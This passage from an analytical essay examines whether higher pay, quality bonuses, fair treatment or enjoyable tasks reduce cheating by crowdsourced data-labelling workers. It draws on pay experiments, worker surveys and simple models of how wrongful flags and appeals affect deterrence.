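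The most direct measure of a worker's labels would be whether they improve a model. A requester could train the model with and without them and compare the results on trusted data. It would be hard to score well without supplying useful labels, but the comparison is a poor basis for one person's pay. If someone supplied 100 of 100,000 labels, their effect would probably be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between training runs. The comparison makes more sense for paying a supplier with thousands of workers, and the supplier would then have a reason to check their work.

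Even a report of a confirmed flaw may not be useful. Stenberg describes a growing number of reports in which an AI model has found a strange combination of curl's options that misbehaves but that nobody would ever use. Such a flaw can count as a real vulnerability even if fixing it makes no user safer. Stenberg now intends to reject more reports of flaws that don't hurt any users or existing applications. That test is closer to what the project wants, but someone still has to read each report and decide.

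## Whether better pay, fairer treatment or enjoyment reduces gaming

Requesters use checks and payment rules to try to make cheating unprofitable. Some researchers, and many workers, think requesters should first ask why people want to cheat. They suggest paying more, treating workers fairly or offering enjoyable tasks. The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because most experiments measured the quality of the work rather than how many people cheated.

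### Higher pay for the same task

Mason and Watts (2009) paid people on Mechanical Turk between 1 and 10 cents to put a shuffled set of traffic-camera pictures back in order. The cameras took a picture every two seconds, so the job was hard when traffic was slow (*The "Dark Matter" of Social Interaction*, a Pennsylvania Gazette report on a talk by Watts). Better-paid workers sorted more sets but no more accurately, so people who were already doing a bad job handed in more bad work.

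The Gazette describes the extra money as a bonus for accuracy, but *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) describes it as a fixed payment per task. A fixed payment would explain the result, because a worker paid the same for any acceptable answer earns most by meeting the minimum standard and starting the next task. Workers who were paid more also thought the task deserved more, so they may not have felt better paid.

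*The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* reports that most researchers who varied pay on the platform found no effect on quality, though some did. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that the early studies used fairly easy tasks, which leave little room for improvement.

The incentive condition gives another reason to expect weak effects, because a raise without decent checks mostly increases what cheats earn. In the 100-task batch with $4 of effort and a worthless account, honest work pays better than cheating once the batch pays more than $4/(*D* − *f*), where *D* is the share of cheats caught and *f* is the share of honest workers wrongly flagged. If *D* − *f* is 0.4, doubling the pay from $5 to $10 reaches that threshold. If it is 0.1, the requester has to pay $40 to reach it.

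### Bonuses for good work

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, make the best case for paying by quality. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 spelling mistakes they had inserted. All workers had a base pay of 50 cents. Some got no bonus, some got an extra $1 regardless of their work, and some got the $1 only if they found 75 percent of the mistakes that other workers found. The researchers also told half of the workers that finding one mistake would guarantee their base pay.

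| Bonus | Ordinary base pay | Guaranteed base pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 1.5 fewer mistakes found |
| $1 for everyone | 1.3 more | About the same as the baseline |
| $1 for good work | 1.3 more | No significant difference from ordinary base pay |

An unconditional raise improved quality in this study, contrary to what Mason and Watts found. Ho and colleagues think workers on ordinary pay feared rejection, didn't know how many mistakes they had to find, and tried harder when they had more pay to lose. Guaranteeing payment removed that fear, and quality fell.

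The quality bonus achieved as much as the unconditional bonus for less money, since only some workers earned it. It cost 47 cents per worker, or about 36 cents for each additional mistake found, compared with 77 cents per additional mistake for the unconditional bonus. Neither was clearly good value, because the requester could have hired a second proofreader at the base rate for 3 cents more than the quality bonus cost. If each proofreader independently finds half of the mistakes, the second would find about five that the first missed.

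In further experiments, an extra dollar of bonus went with 1.4 more mistakes found, but a 5-cent bonus had little effect. A bonus for finding every mistake that others had found worked no better than no bonus, perhaps because some workers gave up. Workers who had to find "25 percent" of the mistakes others found averaged 1.9 more than those who had to find five, although the two targets were practically the same. A worker who knows the exact number can aim for it, but those told to find five didn't stop reading any earlier.

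Bonuses also helped when 800 workers judged whether pairs of pictures were identical. They made no significant difference when 220 workers transcribed handwriting or when 400 transcribed short recordings of people with heavy accents. Workers already transcribed the handwriting with 95 percent accuracy. Accuracy on the recordings was only 75 percent, which left room to improve, but people who spent longer on them did no better. Ho and colleagues therefore advise requesters to run a small trial on fixed pay first, and to offer a bonus only if workers who take more time do better work. Otherwise workers can't earn the bonus by trying harder, and it could even encourage them to game the task with a transcription program.

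Yin and colleagues offered bonuses of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for clicking a button more than 400 times in three minutes, or for finding all five differences between two pictures. The size of the bonus affected neither quality nor effort. Ho and colleagues reply that even 4 cents was large compared with the base pay of 1 cent, and that the experiment offered every group a bonus.

Changes in the bonus did affect the work. Each worker did two tasks in a row, and those whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents lost 64 clicks compared with those whose bonus stayed at 32. A platform that cuts its rates may therefore get worse work than one that paid the low rate all along. But Yin and colleagues discarded about a fifth of the workers because they couldn't say afterwards whether the bonus had changed. That is sensible for studying how people react to a bonus, but it probably also removed many workers who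 weren't reading.

Shaw, Horton and Chen tested 14 incentive schemes in an experiment. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), social incentives had no measurable effect. The two best schemes, the Bayesian truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with others, both based pay on comparison with other workers. Each raised the average number of correct answers by almost 0.5 from the control group's 2.08. Workers could collude to avoid the penalty, as they can with any scheme that pays for agreement.

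### The case for relying on interest

On the other side, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*, the published version of their paper on the economics of human data, argue that relying on money makes the data worse. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People often do careful work without pay because they find it meaningful or sociable, as on Wikipedia and Reddit.
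2. When people expect a reward for something they enjoy, they come to see the reward as their reason for doing it, and their interest fades.
3. Platforms respond with more rewards and tighter control, which weakens interest further. Cutting jobs into tiny, repetitive pieces does the same.
4. Workers who no longer care about a task look for shortcuts, such as having a chatbot do it.
5. Requesters should therefore build settings in which people want to take part, such as games, and use rewards sparingly.

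The second step rests on a 1973 experiment by Lepper and colleagues with preschool children who liked drawing. Some expected a reward for drawing, some got one as a surprise, and some got none. Afterwards, the children who had expected a reward spent much less of their free time drawing than the others. Their drawings were also slightly worse.

This result applies poorly to people who work for income. The main finding is about what the children did after the rewards stopped, and requesters don't expect workers to keep labelling owls without pay. The children also already enjoyed drawing, whereas few people labelled owls for fun before they were paid to do it. The children were rewarded for drawing at all, however well they drew, so the drop in quality is a better argument against paying per task than against paying for quality.

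Very small bonuses, which are common in crowdsourcing, may make work worse rather than better. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered 50 questions from IQ tests. A large enough bonus for correct answers improved results, but students offered a very small bonus did worse than those offered none.

The least supported step in the argument is that workers who lose interest start to cheat. A test would have to measure workers' interest before and after they are paid, then count the shortcuts they take. Workers rarely used ChatGPT for Prolific submissions, which suggests that payment alone doesn't drive most people to cheat.

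The evidence that pointless work lowers quality is better. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers to label medical images. They told one group that they were marking tumour cells to help researchers, gave a second group no context, and told a third that their labels would be discarded. Believing they were helping researchers led workers to label more images but didn't significantly improve quality. The third group labelled about as many images as the group without context, but less well. Telling workers what their labels are for is easy and worth doing, though it probably won't stop anyone who came only for the money.

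### Whether unpaid work and games escape gaming

People who want points still have an incentive to cheat when they aren't paid, as shown by the players who pasted "bequeathing" into Google's labelling game. Santy and colleagues say that text from language models is flooding the open internet, including the kinds of sites they hold up as good examples. Unpaid contributors can also turn against the people who profit from their work. Some users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, deliberately altered or deleted their posts to hinder AI training, which is closer to data poisoning than to gaming.

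Santy and colleagues concede that the labelling games also didn't last. They know of no machine-learning project that has kept collecting data through games over the long term. Science projects have done better, such as Zooniverse, where volunteers classify galaxies, and FoldIt, a game about folding proteins. This may be because their volunteers care about the result, and it is harder to get people to care about a company's chatbot.

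Players of the ESP Game drifted towards common words because the game rewarded quick matches, and a boring job with the same rule would have the same problem. The studies of the game didn't compare a more enjoyable version with a duller one, so they can't show that fun itself made the labels worse. Santy and colleagues cite one project, CommonsenseQA 2.0, in which adding scores and competition improved both participation and the data.

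Their most promising idea is to collect data as a by-product of something people do anyway. A robot vacuum cleaner records the layout of a room while it cleans, and people playing Minecraft talk to each other about what they are building. Nobody is paid or scored for the data, so there is no metric to game. But a requester who needs to distinguish owls from falcons can't rely on players bringing it up, and people may reasonably object to a company recording their homes or conversations.

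### What workers say about the metrics

Workers explain poor work more simply, saying that the metrics often penalize care. In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) asked 391 US workers on Mechanical Turk to comment on the platform's terms, and 437 of the 1,092 comments concerned rejected work. Workers accepted that requesters should reject careless or dishonest answers, but many described rejections they thought unfair.

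Requesters could refuse payment without giving a reason and still keep the work, and Amazon stayed out of disputes. One worker entered the code shown at the end of a survey, but the requester rejected the work because the code was "old". Another failed for skipping a translation question that wasn't in the survey. A third accidentally submitted an unfinished task by pressing Enter.

Such rejections change how honest people work. They avoid new requesters and choose short, simple tasks so that they lose less if their work is rejected. One worker used a character counter to write 50 characters more than the minimum. Another said that many people put hours into "research into avoiding unfair rejections", time that could have gone to honest requesters. These workers are managing a metric without cheating anyone, but people who do want to cheat could use the same skills.

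Contractors for large AI companies describe similar pressures in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a report by the union Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity. It draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt that it was often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87 percent said they regularly got tasks for which they had too little training. The report also lists unpaid training time and unclear evaluation metrics among the workers' problems.

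If a company pays for three minutes on a task that takes five to do properly, a worker on the survey's median wage of $15 an hour effectively earns $9 an hour by taking the full five minutes. Rushing to finish in three brings the rate back to $15. Hourly pay should in principle remove the need to hurry, but Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that a labelling firm may still set productivity quotas for its hourly staff.

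Unpaid waiting lowers effective hourly pay further. Two thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid for that time. Someone who works the median 29 paid hours a week and spends another eight waiting unpaid earns about $11.76 an hour.

Neither source shows how common unfair treatment is. McInnis and colleagues asked specifically about the platform's terms and couldn't check individual stories, and they acknowledge that they heard only the workers' side. The union has an interest in the result. But the workers' complaints are specific and fit the incentives of requesters and platforms.

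### How wrongful flags weaken deterrence

Companies sometimes record their own mistakes. Exposed Scale AI files named nearly 1,000 "mistakenly banned" people, according to Business Insider. That would be only about 0.1 percent of Outlier's workers, based on noyb's count of them. But the list may cover just part of the workforce, and it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

Wrongful flags hurt the requester as well as the worker. They directly reduce what honest work pays, and they also make an account less valuable, since an honest worker can't expect to keep it for long. Suppose an account is valuable only because it gives access to more batches like the earlier one, with $5 of pay for $4 of effort, and a flag costs the worker both the batch's pay and the account. The value *V* of the account to an honest worker then satisfies

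*V* = (1 − *f*)(5 + *V*) − 4,

which gives *V* = (1 − 5*f*)/*f*. Putting this into the incentive condition shows how many cheats the requester has to catch.

| Honest workers wrongly flagged per batch | Value of an account | Cheats the requester must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $95 | More than 5% |
| 5% | $15 | More than 25% |
| 10% | $5 | More than 50% |
| 20% | $0 | Impossible |

In this example the requester has to flag cheats more than five times as often as honest workers. In general, *D*/*f* has to exceed *w*/(*w* − *c*), where *w* is the pay per task and *c* the cost of honest effort. Raising the pay from 5 to 8 cents a task lowers the required ratio from five to two. Better pay and fewer mistakes can therefore substitute for each other. Neither the pay experiments nor the workers' accounts show this alone. The calculation assumes that workers value future earnings as much as present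 ones and can't buy a cheap replacement account.

Workers rarely know how often requesters actually approve work, so they respond to the risk they perceive. In Ho and colleagues' model, workers weigh the extra effort of better work against how much they believe it raises their chance of getting paid. Suppose they believe that requesters approve 95 percent of careful batches and 60 percent of careless ones. Careful work then adds $1.75 to the average pay they expect for a $5 batch. If stories of arbitrary rejections lower the approval rate they expect for careful batches to 80 percent, careful work adds only $1.

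### Appeals, partial pay and disclosure

Appeals can reduce wrongful flags without weakening the checks much. Suppose 900 honest workers and 100 cheats each do a batch, and the requester flags 10 percent of the honest workers and half of the cheats. That is 140 people, 90 of them honest. Suppose appeals then clear 80 percent of the flagged honest workers and 10 percent of the flagged cheats. The share of honest workers flagged, *f*, falls from 10 to 2 percent, while the share of cheats flagged, *D*, falls only from 50 to 45 percent. An account is then worth $45 instead of $5, and the ratio of *D* to *f* rises from five to more than 22. This requires reviewing up to 140 appeals.

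McInnis and colleagues suggest an appeal button that would also warn the requester when many people report the same fault. Their own experience supports the warning function. When they introduced a programming error into a task, 36 workers emailed them within minutes. The researchers took the task down and answered everyone, and workers' ratings of them were higher at the end of the day than before.

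They also suggest ending a task as soon as a worker fails a check, so that an honest person who slips loses less time and can withdraw without a rejection on record. But, as with visible checks, this shows cheats which question was the check. A third proposal is to let workers fix rejected work. This makes sense for a long essay, but checking a bird label twice costs more than buying a new one. McInnis and colleagues didn't test whether any of these measures reduces gaming.

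The proofreading experiment provides indirect evidence on partial pay. It suggests that guaranteeing the base pay lowers quality unless the requester adds a bonus for good work. In the 100-task batch, guaranteeing half of the $5 leaves only $2.50 of pay at risk. If the account is worth $20, the necessary *D* − *f* rises only from 0.16 to 0.18, so the guarantee protects honest workers without requiring much better checks. If the account is worthless, no check can make honest work more profitable than cheating, because a cheat risks $2.50 to save $4 of effort. Partial pay therefore suits workers with an established record better than anonymous newcomers.

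Asking workers to disclose AI use is the least certain remedy, and it soon stopped working at the open-source project curl. Workers on Prolific who secretly use ChatGPT almost never lose pay for it, so a worker who cares only about money does better not to disclose it unless the requester promises to pay anyway.
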